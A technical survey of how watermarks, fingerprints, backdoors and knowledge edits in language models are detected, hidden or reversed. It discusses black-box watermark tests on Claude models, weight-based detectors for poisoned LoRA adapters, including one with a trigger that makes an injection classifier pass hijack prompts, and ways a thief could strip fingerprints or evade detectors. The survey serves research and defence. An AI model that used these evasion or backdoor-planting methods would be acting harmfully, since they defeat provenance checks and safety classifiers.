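In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed a test for each of three common families of watermark. The tests need neither the watermark key nor a reference model. An outsider prompts the model and checks its replies for a pattern that an unmarked model should not produce.

Red-Green watermarks use a secret rule, based on the last few tokens, to divide the vocabulary into green tokens, whose scores they raise, and red tokens, whose scores they leave unchanged. To test for this, Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with one of four fruits. They combine ten verbs with nine digits and collect 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more often than the others, but the digit should hardly affect its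 choice. A watermark might make "plums" green after 3333 and red after 7777, whatever the verb. The researchers then shuffle the 90 results thousands of times and count how often the shuffled results show an equally consistent effect of the digit.

The Fixed-Sampling family replaces the random numbers used for sampling with a fixed secret list and starts each reply at a random position in it. The same prompt and starting position always give the same reply, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different replies to each prompt. Sending one open-ended prompt 1,000 times should produce about 251 different replies from this model and 1,000 from an unmarked one. With a list of 2,048 numbers, it should produce about 791, which is still easy to distinguish from 1,000.

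Cache-Augmented watermarks switch off when a context has occurred before. To detect one, a tester prompts the model to choose between two fruits 75 times after the same context has come up and 75 times after the record of past contexts has been cleared. If the model picks each fruit in different proportions under the two conditions, it probably has such a watermark.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models that they had watermarked themselves. In the typical run, each test detected the watermark family it was designed for and did not flag the other families or unmarked models. The reported results are medians over 100 repetitions, so each test succeeded at least half the time, but its exact failure rate can't be determined from them. At the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o, the tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 on average.

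These tests need only text, so they apply equally to watermarks embedded in the weights and those added during sampling. But the Red-Green test would miss the bias watermark of Christ and colleagues, which favours the same tokens in every context and so looks like part of the model's normal token distribution. The test may also fail to detect watermarks that a model has learned imperfectly, because their signal may be too weak.

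Gloaguen and colleagues modified an existing watermarking scheme so that it marks text only when the next words are sufficiently unpredictable. In preliminary tests, this made the watermark stealthier but weakened the signal that the owner relies on.

### Tests on deployed models

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of these watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the providers had said these models were watermarked, so nobody could tell whether the tests had missed anything.

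In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced that models released after 2 August would carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text uses secret keys and the preceding tokens to favour some candidate words over others during sampling. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the Red-Green test to Claude Fable 5.1 between 6 and 13 September. The test detected no watermark in ten initial configurations, though Anthropic said the model was watermarked.

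Experiments on a small Qwen model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unwatermarked when the same context has already occurred in the reply. If a provider also checks the prompt for repeated contexts, copying "3333" from the prompt turns the watermark off where the test measures it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard watermark scored 9 on the test, while this variant and the unmarked model both scored 1. The rest of the variant's text still carried the watermark. It is unknown whether Anthropic's version works this way.

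More queries don't always help much. When Desyatirikov weakened the Qwen watermark to a single key, the test detected it in 7% of trials with 100 samples per combination and in 13% with 1,000. With two keys, ten samples were enough to detect it in every trial.

Changing the prompts introduced other problems. One design described a number, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3, instead of writing it out in the prompt. This caused a false alarm on the unmarked Qwen model, which associated certain digits with certain fruits. Another design worked on Qwen but raised an alarm on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked.

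In the final design, Desyatirikov gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without the spaces before choosing a fruit. Only the last digit varied. He measured the difference in one fruit's share between the digit that favoured it most and the digit that favoured it least, averaged over the sentence openings, so a value of 0.57 means 57 percentage points. By 8 November Anthropic also listed two older models as watermarked, so he tested them again and added two newer ones.

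| Claude model | Tested in 2026 | Listed as watermarked | Shift between digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 |

The September result for Fable is less clear than it looks. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some final digits drew over twice as many refusals as others. Desyatirikov had decided in advance to call the test inconclusive if refusals depended on the number, and a filter that blocked certain replies could have produced part of the pattern. An unmarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 0.59 with the same prompts, so a large shift alone doesn't prove that a model is watermarked.

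Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence. Its shift on identical prompts grew from 0.12 to 0.47 after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, it refused none of them, and its pattern of favoured digits closely matched Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). A shared secret key would explain the match, but an accidental preference in one model would not. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed anything else about the model in between, and Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. The main test on Sonnet 5 in November also fell just short of the threshold set in advance. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for the shift in Fable, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

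Comparing the same model with and without the watermark worked best, but outsiders can rarely do this. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that providers let a trusted auditor switch the watermark on and off. The auditor could then collect samples with and without the watermark and judge which a disputed text resembles, without learning the key. This would help a regulator check a provider's claims, but a thief running a stolen model has no reason to offer such a switch.

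Much less is public about the mark in Miqu, Mistral's leaked model. It could be a trigger, a statistical pattern in the text or something readable only from the weights. Tests for text watermarks would not find a trigger, because they check for a statistical pattern across ordinary replies.

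## Detectors trained on many marked and unmarked models

An auditor who has the weights of a leaked model such as Miqu, but not an unmarked original, can't look for a mark by comparing the two. If the auditor knows how a marking method works, they can instead train many models, half with a mark and half without, and take the same measurements from each, such as the weights of one layer. They then train a classifier, usually a small neural network, to separate the two groups, and apply it to the suspect model. If each marked model carries a different secret, the classifier can succeed only by finding traces that the method leaves regardless of the secret.

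An auditor can train a detector on many models known to be marked or unmarked, then use it to guess whether a suspect model is marked. Researchers call this a property inference attack because they first used the method to infer properties of a model's training data. The early experiments used image classifiers small enough for an auditor to train hundreds or thousands of them.

### How a stored message widens the weights

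Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) introduced the first watermark that an owner reads directly from the weights, in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, set out the method step by step. The owner arranges the weights of one layer, averaged over the layer's filters, as a vector w. The secret is a random matrix with one column, a_j, for each bit of the message. The owner calculates

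y_j = σ(w · a_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and reads bit j as 1 if y_j is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. To store a chosen message b, the owner adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss E₀:

loss = E₀ − λ Σ [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)].

The penalty is small when every y_j is close to its bit, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the model's main task.

For example, if the weights are w = (0.2, −0.1) and the column is a = (1, 3), the projection w · a is −0.1, so y is 0.475 and the owner reads a 0. If the bit should be 1, the penalty pushes w in the direction of a. Adding 0.05 × (1, 3) gives w = (0.25, 0.05), which raises the projection to 0.4 and y to 0.60, so the owner reads a 1.

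The penalty pushes each projection in proportion to b_j − y_j, which shrinks but never reaches zero because σ only approaches 0 and 1. The penalty therefore keeps moving the projections away from zero even after every bit is correct. This adds a mixture of the secret columns to w and spreads its entries more widely. Suppose w has 10,000 entries with a standard deviation of 0.01, the columns contain standard normal numbers, and the message has 256 bits. Before marking, the projections have a standard deviation of 1, and about half the bits are right by chance. The smallest change to w that moves every projection to 5 or −5 raises the standard deviation of the weights to about 0.0128. For a 32-bit message, it would rise only to about 0.0104. An auditor can detect this increase without the secret matrix if the standard deviation varies by less than that among unmarked models of the same kind.

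Wang and Kerschbaum reported such a shift in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their later paper *RIGA* (2021) says that inspecting the distribution of the weights was enough to detect the watermark. They also found that a thief could erase the watermark by embedding a new message with their own random matrix.

### Detecting trigger-based marks

A watermark made of a trigger and its response doesn't require any particular projection of the weights, so there is no obvious reason for their distribution to widen. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a trained detector could still find such watermarks. They marked classifiers of handwritten digits so that any image stamped with the word "TEST", or overlaid with a fixed noise pattern, received a label chosen by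 the owner. Their detector was a two-layer network that took as input the weights and biases of each model's first layer and the average activation of every layer on ordinary images.

For the stamped word, the detector classified all 33 test models correctly after training on 294 models. For the noise pattern, 113 training models were enough for perfect classification. Shafieinejad and colleagues say the attack also covers a third kind of mark, a set of unrelated abstract images with assigned labels, but they report no detection results for it. A perfect score on 33 models is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

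These marks were also unusually heavy. The stamped images equalled about a tenth of the training data and all had the same label, so one digit had about 20% of the labels instead of 10%. The detector may have detected this imbalance, or changes in the first layer caused by training on the same stamp so often. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that the first layer's average weights differed between marked and unmarked models. This is good evidence that marking by trigger can leave traces in the weights, but a language model that memorises ten short phrases has to change much less of its behaviour.

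### Training a mark against a detector

Wang and Kerschbaum's solution was for the owner to use a detector too. In RIGA, the owner first trains 500 unmarked models and collects their weights. A detector network then learns to distinguish these weights from those of the model being marked, while that model learns to avoid detection. The two take turns, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake examples and another tries to recognise them. If D(w) is the detector's estimate of the probability that weights w are unmarked, the marked model minimises

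loss = E₀ + λ₁ × (error in reading the message) − λ₂ log D(w).

The last term falls as the detector classifies the weights as more normal. RIGA also replaces Uchida's secret matrix with a secret neural network that extracts the message, which makes the mark harder to overwrite.

Wang and Kerschbaum tested the hiding term with three watermarks: Uchida's, RIGA's own and DeepSigns, which stores bits in a layer's average activations for selected inputs. For each watermark, with and without hiding, they trained a new detector on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked models. They assumed an auditor who knew the training data, the network's design and which layer held the mark. Bellafqira and Coatrieux later ran the same kind of attack on their own method, DICTION, using 700 marked and 700 unmarked digit classifiers.

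| Mark | Models for training the detector | Test models | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped word (Shafieinejad and colleagues) | 294 | 33 | 100% |
| Noise pattern (Shafieinejad and colleagues) | 113 | Not stated | 100% |
| Three watermarks without hiding (Wang and Kerschbaum) | 2,048 for each | 200 | Above 95% |
| The same three with hiding (Wang and Kerschbaum) | 2,048 for each | 200 | Rarely above 60% |
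| DICTION (Bellafqira and Coatrieux) | 1,400 | 200 | About 50% |

DeepSigns was the hardest of the three to detect when the marks were not hidden, and Wang and Kerschbaum also describe its detection rate more cautiously, as above 90%. Since half the test models were marked, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of 0.9, and 60% to 0.2. Hiding the marks therefore removed most, but perhaps not all, of the detector's advantage.

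Training such a detector also takes a lot of computation. Bellafqira and Coatrieux point out that training one ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on a standard collection of photographs takes about 14 days on a single older graphics processor. The 500 unmarked models that RIGA needs would take 19 years on that processor, and the 2,048 models for the auditor's detector would take 78 years. Either side could spread the work over many processors, but almost no one could train hundreds of large language models from scratch.

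### What one failed detector proves about the next

Wang and Kerschbaum define covertness much like formal undetectability, and an experiment with one type of detector can't establish that. Their result is still stronger evidence than evading the detector used during marking, because the auditor's detector was new and had been trained on hidden marks, so it could have learned to detect any traces the hiding process left.

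But it looked for them in the same layer that the owner had disguised. During marking, the owner's detector also received the weights only in sorted order, since the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Sorting keeps the histogram of the weights but discards their arrangement. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sorted entries, but the first has rank two and the second has rank one. A model can therefore match the histogram of unmarked models perfectly and still have unusual singular values. The hiding term doesn't penalize these, or traces in other layers.

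The DICTION result is less conclusive. This method stores its message in the activations that random noise images produce in one layer, and a secret network translates those activations into bits. Bellafqira and Coatrieux expect this not to disturb how the model processes ordinary images, so they don't train the mark against a detector of marked models. The detector they tested was right about 50% of the time on new models, but it never exceeded 60% even on the models it had trained on. A network with enough capacity can usually memorise 1,400 training examples even if they contain no useful pattern, so the failure to fit them suggests that the detector was too small or poorly trained.

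Running the same detector on Uchida's watermark, which others had detected easily, would have been a simple check, but Bellafqira and Coatrieux don't report doing so. If the detector had succeeded there, its failure on DICTION would be stronger evidence that DICTION is hard to detect. The test set is also small. With 200 models, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57%, or an advantage of 0.14.

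### Classifiers for altered language-model adapters

LoRA makes this approach practical for language models because a short training run can produce another adapter for comparison. The owner of an adapter publishes only two thin matrices, whose product is the weight difference ΔW between the adapted and original models. An auditor can therefore get ΔW without subtracting the original model's weights, and so has more information than the auditors of the image classifiers had. The auditor loses this advantage if the publisher merges the adapter into a model whose original is unavailable.

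*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors trained for three language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with two to three billion weights. The labelled examples for each model were 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. The poisoned adapters responded to the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples.

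The detector examines the four attention matrices in one layer. For each, it calculates five statistics of ΔW:

- its largest singular value;
- its overall size;
- the largest singular value as a share of their total;
- the entropy of these shares, which is lower when a few singular values dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

For example, if a rank-16 adapter has 16 equal singular values, the largest makes up 0.0625 of the total and the entropy is 2.77. If the largest makes up half the total and the other 15 are equal, the entropy falls to 2.05. A logistic regression combines the 20 statistics into one score per adapter, using a weighted sum.

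The detectors made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for each model. With only 50 benign adapters, though, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. They acknowledge that someone who knew the statistics it uses could train an adapter to spread the change over more singular values or matrices.

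The detector also depends on the model and layer. Adapters from the same model family gave more similar measurements than adapters from different families, so each family needed its own labelled examples. In a separate test, the researchers scored layers from 0 to 1 by combining several measures of how well poisoned adapters separated from benign ones. Layer 9 scored 0.07, and layer 21, which they chose for the detector, scored 0.79.

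### Measuring detection with AUC

These detectors give each model a score, and the auditor flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more marked models but raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of marked models caught against the share of unmarked models flagged, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random marked model scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

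The distinguishing advantage depends on the threshold and on how the scores are distributed, so an intermediate AUC doesn't determine it. If the scores of marked and unmarked models follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.65 gives an advantage of about 0.21 at the best threshold.

Khilar, in surveying detectors that use only weights, describes their performance as falling from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at seven billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is the source of these figures, which measure how well a single statistic performs, rather than a trained classifier like the one above.

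Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. The poisoned ones labelled any prompt as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of ΔW in all 196 altered matrices, adjusted for their dimensions, and calculated the standard deviation of these sizes. On the smaller Qwen model, every poisoned adapter had a higher standard deviation than every clean one, but on the larger Qwen model the ranges overlapped almost completely.

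| Statistic | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Llama, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, feed-forward matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average size, attention matrices | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Adapters, poisoned and clean | 30 and 4 | 19 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

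The larger model's AUC of 0.645 is based on only 19 poisoned and four clean adapters. Pairing each poisoned adapter with each clean one gives 76 pairs, and the poisoned adapter had the higher score in 49 of them. With this many adapters, the AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.16 even if poisoning had no effect on the statistic. The result could therefore come from a weak detector or from one that does no better than chance.

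The perfect scores on Llama are even less certain. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones, and Lelle tried many statistics. The perfect separation on the smaller Qwen model would have only a 1 in 46,376 chance of arising this way.

Lelle attributes the fall to random variation between training runs, which masked the effect of poisoning. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but by only about a quarter of it on the larger one. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. Testing more clean adapters would measure this variation more accurately but wouldn't reduce it.

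Model size alone can't explain the pattern, since the statistic that worked best on the smaller Qwen model nearly failed on the even smaller Llama model. Even on the same model, the thresholds depended on the adapter's rank. Lelle found that the threshold set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from an adapter's files and calibrate a separate threshold for each rank, but this takes new labelled examples for each setting.

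Another test runs the adapter on prompts with various prefixes and looks for prefixes that change its answers unusually often. Lelle set the threshold for this test on the smaller Qwen model, and it also worked on the larger one, where it flagged all six poisoned adapters in the sample and passed the single clean one. But the test depends on trying the right kind of prefix. When none of the prefixes mentioned an RFC, it missed six of the smaller model's 30 poisoned adapters. The weight statistic caught all six.

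### Conflicting signals and the role of reference sets

The two adapter studies differ on which traces a backdoor leaves. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the share of the largest singular value alone separated backdoored from clean adapters with average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.83, while the overall size of ΔW reached only 0.57 to 0.61. Lelle found that size separated the two groups well on the smaller Qwen model, while measures of how strongly a few singular values dominated did little better than chance.

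The results may differ partly because the studies examined different weights. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning raised the average size of feed-forward updates by about 2% to 3%, but of attention updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, so their adapters had to store the backdoor there. The studies also differed in their training data. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters learned the same task from the same examples, apart from the added poisoned ones, so the comparison was fair. The other study's benign adapters covered eight datasets. If the ordinary training data for its poisoned adapters was different, the detector could have used that difference.

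TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, tested detection on a larger scale. In its competitions, teams received models labelled as backdoored or clean, then classified new models. Huster and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained linear classifiers on the weights. The ninth round had three language tasks, each with three model designs, so the 210 training models provided only about 23 for each of the nine classifiers, and many classifiers performed poorly. When the researchers added models from the competition's test set, which was three times the size of the training set, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

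That improvement shows how much a shortage of labelled models can limit detection. But on question answering, the hardest task, the classifiers also did better on two simpler designs than on the more complex RoBERTa. This fits an earlier conjecture that a trigger leaves fainter traces in a model with spare capacity than in a full one, because the spare capacity lets the model store the trigger without disturbing much else.

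The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), as Khilar quotes it, concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex designs. The effects of model size and reference sets are hard to separate in practice, because larger models are also more expensive to train in the numbers that a reference set requires. LoRA lowers that cost considerably, but Lelle's results suggest that cheaper examples won't help if the measured trace is smaller than the normal variation between training runs. Some newer methods need no marked examples because they compare the suspect model only with clean fine-tuned models.

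Neither adapter study tested an owner's fingerprint. A fingerprint written with LoRA might leave similar traces, but the proportion of trigger examples in its training data can be very different. Instructional Fingerprinting, the method of Jiashu Xu and colleagues, uses one fingerprint pair for every five ordinary instructions, so about 17% of the examples carry the mark, compared with at most 5% in the training data for the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The detector for those adapters would miss a fingerprint written with FPEdit, however large the change, because it examines only attention matrices and FPEdit changes only feed-forward ones. An auditor looking for edits would need a detector that examines feed-forward matrices and was trained on edited models.

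## What knowledge edits reveal in the weights

Researchers have built several tools for examining edited models, because knowledge editing also lets people with few resources plant false claims in a model before sharing it online. They test these tools on factual edits, such as one that makes a model place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow. The tools are meant to determine whether someone edited the model, which matrices they changed, what they wrote, and whether an auditor can undo the edit.

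An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones to find the changed matrices, and can undo the edit by restoring those matrices, but still has to work out what knowledge the edit changed. Without the original weights, all four questions are hard to answer.

### Checking one suspected fact at a time

In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao, Schlötterer and Seifert trained classifiers to tell whether a model's answer comes from an edit. They edited GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-weight GPT-J with four methods: ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers; and the hypernetwork methods MEND and Malmen. For each fact, they gave the edited model a paraphrase of the editing prompt and recorded the last layer's vector for the final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The classifiers took one or both of these as input.

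This can work because editors make the new answer's probability unusually high. ROME and MEND raised probabilities the most and Malmen the least. MEND also raised them for unedited facts, which makes the signal less specific. A simple projection of the last-layer vectors separated edited from unedited facts after ROME and, to a lesser extent, after MEMIT, but not after MEND or Malmen.

The classifier works without the original weights, but it needs a prompt for each suspected fact and known edits to train on. The auditor can make those edits in another model built on the same base.

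An auditor looking for a fingerprint has no list of suspected triggers, but the operator of a copy could run such a classifier on every query and withhold replies that look edited. The operator would have difficulty telling a memorised response from ordinary answers that the model gives with equal confidence, such as the capital of France.

### Finding the edited matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked from the edited model's weights instead of a list of suspected facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, mostly with edits made using ROME and its variant R-ROME.

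Their method locates an edit from the directions of a matrix's rows. The rows of a ROME update all lie on one line but can point either way along it, like (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4) in the 2×2 example. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the update's rows point the same way, so the edit shifts the rows of the whole matrix towards one direction. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact. This increase is large enough to identify the edited matrix by comparing it with those in other layers. In Llama 3, about half the update's rows point each way, so their effects cancel and the method fails.

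In a second test, the auditor removes the strongest components of a matrix and checks how the model's behavior changes. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, one for each singular value, and a strong enough edit becomes one of the strongest. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the strongest components and had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time. With GPT-J, they got an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage from edited matrices and 1.37 from unedited ones. With Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

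This test needs only the suspect model and some random text. However, an auditor can't tell from a difference in averages how often the test would flag an unedited model. The unedited matrices were also the original pre-trained ones, and a fine-tuned matrix might be more sensitive to losing its top components.

### Undoing an edit without the original

Removing the top components can also undo the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix was nearly identical in direction to the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the top components. Youssef and colleagues removed a chosen number of them and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. These are the best results for single edits:

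| Editor | Model | Components removed | Original token restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT | Mistral | 54 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71.0% | 0.8% |

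The method removes planted answers more reliably than it restores the old ones. Matching only the first token is also a lenient test of restoration. Before an edit made Llama 3 say that Tim Tebow plays soccer, the model's continuation was "for the New York Mets". After restoration, it was "for the New York Jets". The two continuations share a first token but name teams in different sports.

An auditor without the original model can't measure the restoration rate, so they have to guess how many components to remove. Removing a few too many makes little difference with ROME, but with MEND on GPT-J, removing two components instead of one cut the rate from 71% to 11%.

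AlphaEdit is much harder to undo. The best results were 81% on GPT-2 XL, after removing 475 components (about 30%) from each edited matrix, and 64% on Llama 3, after removing 2,162 (about 53%). Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection keeps the edit out of the strongest components. They found no loss on six standard language tests after reversing ROME edits in Llama 3, but they removed only 15 components for that check.

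### Reading the planted answer from the matrix

To find out what an edit says, Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, which treats the edited matrix as the input to the model:

1. The auditor collects 600 edited versions of one matrix, each containing a different known edit.
2. They put each version into the model in turn and, in place of a question, feed in the same five invented tokens with random vectors.
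3. They train other weights in the model, for instance the rest of the edited layer, until each version makes the model produce its own planted answer.
4. They put in the suspect matrix and read the answer.

On new ROME edits, EditScope identified the planted answer 99.4% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 and 91.2% for Qwen 2.5. Its accuracy was still at least 87% on kinds of fact that were absent from training. It also worked on MEND (over 99%) and on MEMIT with Qwen (91%), though less well on MEMIT with Mistral (66%). On AlphaEdit it failed almost completely, with 1.9% on GPT-2 XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues explain this difference by saying that most editors overfit, giving the new answer far too much weight, and AlphaEdit avoids this.

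EditScope never takes the original matrix as input, but in practice an auditor would need it to make the training versions. Each version is the original plus one edit, and averaging all 600 would come close to reconstructing the original. An auditor with only the suspect model could make 600 versions by adding one further edit to it each time, but every version would also contain the unknown edit, and training would tend to teach EditScope to ignore it.

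A simpler classifier can predict what kind of fact an edit concerns, such as someone's birthplace or employer. It picked the right kind out of 30 options 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% by chance.

### What the rows of ΔW say about the subject

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the privacy risk from an attacker who has a model's weights from before and after an edit. If a company edits a model to erase a person's phone number, the change in the weights may reveal whose number it was.

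The attack uses the row space of ΔW, which is everything that can be made by adding multiples of its rows. In the 2×2 example with C equal to the identity, this is the line along the key (1, 2). The attacker runs each name on a list of candidates through the original model to get its key k, then calculates

ρ = (length of the part of k that lies in the row space) / (length of k).

The true key (1, 2) scores 1, the similar key (1, 1) scores 0.95, and (2, −1), at right angles, scores 0.

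If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the rows lie along (1, 8) instead, and a wrong candidate can outscore the true key. Here (0, 1) scores 0.99, while the true key, (1, 2), scores 0.94. Multiplying ΔW by C corrects this because it turns (1, 8) into (4, 8), which has the same direction as (1, 2). The attacker therefore needs an estimate of C, but a rough one is enough. For MEMIT, an estimate from 100 text samples worked as well as one from the usual 100,000.

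AlphaEdit's projection P removes information that no multiplication can restore. If P keeps only the second coordinate, the update's rows lie along (0, 1), and the keys (1, 2) and (5, 2) leave the same trace. The attacker therefore has to apply P to the candidates' keys too and compare the results with the rows. In this two-dimensional example, every candidate whose key has a non-zero second coordinate then fits perfectly, but in a real model P keeps enough directions to tell different names apart.

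If an edit changes N facts at once, ΔW normally has rank N, so the attacker can count the facts. The rows of ΔWC span the keys of all N subjects, and the attacker picks the N candidates whose keys best fit that span. Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 2,000 candidates. For batches of 100 edits, they identified 94% to 99% of the subjects. A method that compared only the two models' outputs identified 43% to 96%. When they expanded the list to ten million names for MEMIT edits, the weight-based method's accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

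AlphaEdit gave little protection here, with 95% to 99% of subjects identified. Its projection hides an edit well from EditScope but poorly from someone who can subtract the original weights from the edited ones and knows which editor made it.

Sun and colleagues look for the question that goes with each subject by trying 1,000 question templates on both models and checking which gives the largest relative fall in uncertainty about the next token. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, the right template ranked first for about half of the MEMIT subjects and in the top 20 for at least 94%. On zsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts, it ranked first for only 8% to 33%.

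### Disguising the row space

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update. Suppose the decoy's key is (2, −1). Adding it to the true key gives (3, 1), and the disguised update has rows

(1.2, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.2).

The true key still returns (3, 1), but it and the decoy's key now both score 0.71, so the attacker can't tell which subject the editor meant. The disguise also makes the update 41% larger and changes the output for the decoy's input, which the plain update left alone, from (2, −1) to (4, −2).

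The experiments show the same trade-off. With 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, disguising the edits raised the average rank of the true subjects among the 2,000 candidates from 51, almost perfect for the attacker, to 394. 96% of the edits still worked, but answers about the decoy subjects became less accurate. With AlphaEdit, a slightly stronger disguise cut the share of working edits from 100% to 46%. For single ROME edits on CounterFact, even the strongest disguise moved the true subject only from first place to about 17th, so an attacker would have only a short list to check.

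According to a theorem in the paper, an attacker can't tell from the singular structure of ΔW that someone used the disguise. However, the disguised update still has low rank and changes the same few matrices, so it hides the subject of the edit but not the edit itself.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the top components undoes useful edits along with harmful ones. In September 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to choose which edits to undo in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*. It requires the edited model and a prompt for each fact to reverse, but not the original model.

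The method gives every entry in the top singular vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink it. Training adjusts the gates so that, for the selected facts, the model behaves as if all the top components were gone. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last one in the subject's name, where editors usually attach a fact. The method can then remove one edit from a component that contains several and keep the others, if different edits occupy different entries.

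Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 CounterFact edits into each model and reversed 50. The table gives the share of next tokens that matched the edited model for facts they wanted to keep, and the original model for facts they wanted to reverse:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, kept | GPT-2 XL, reversed | Llama 3, kept | Llama 3, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 96% | 84% | 76% |
| MEMIT | 84% | 82% | 55% | 59% |
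| AlphaEdit | 84% | 84% | 57% | 50% |

Removing the top components preserved only 21% to 48% of the edits meant to stay. A simpler alternative preserved 77% to 96%, more than the gates did. It used AlphaEdit to edit the selected facts back towards the answers the model gives without the top components. On zsRE, the gates usually did better.

This precision is of little use to a thief who wants to remove every fingerprint at once. It would matter if the owner had also edited in corrections that the thief wanted to keep, and the thief had already identified the triggers in the query log.

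### Edits confined to one prompt

To avoid ROME's side effects on similar inputs, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, use a single neuron that responds only to inputs very close to the trigger. They prove that the chance of a random prompt activating the edit is at most √p, where p is the chance that two random prompts have internal vectors too similar for such a neuron to separate. If p is one in a million, the limit is one in a thousand.

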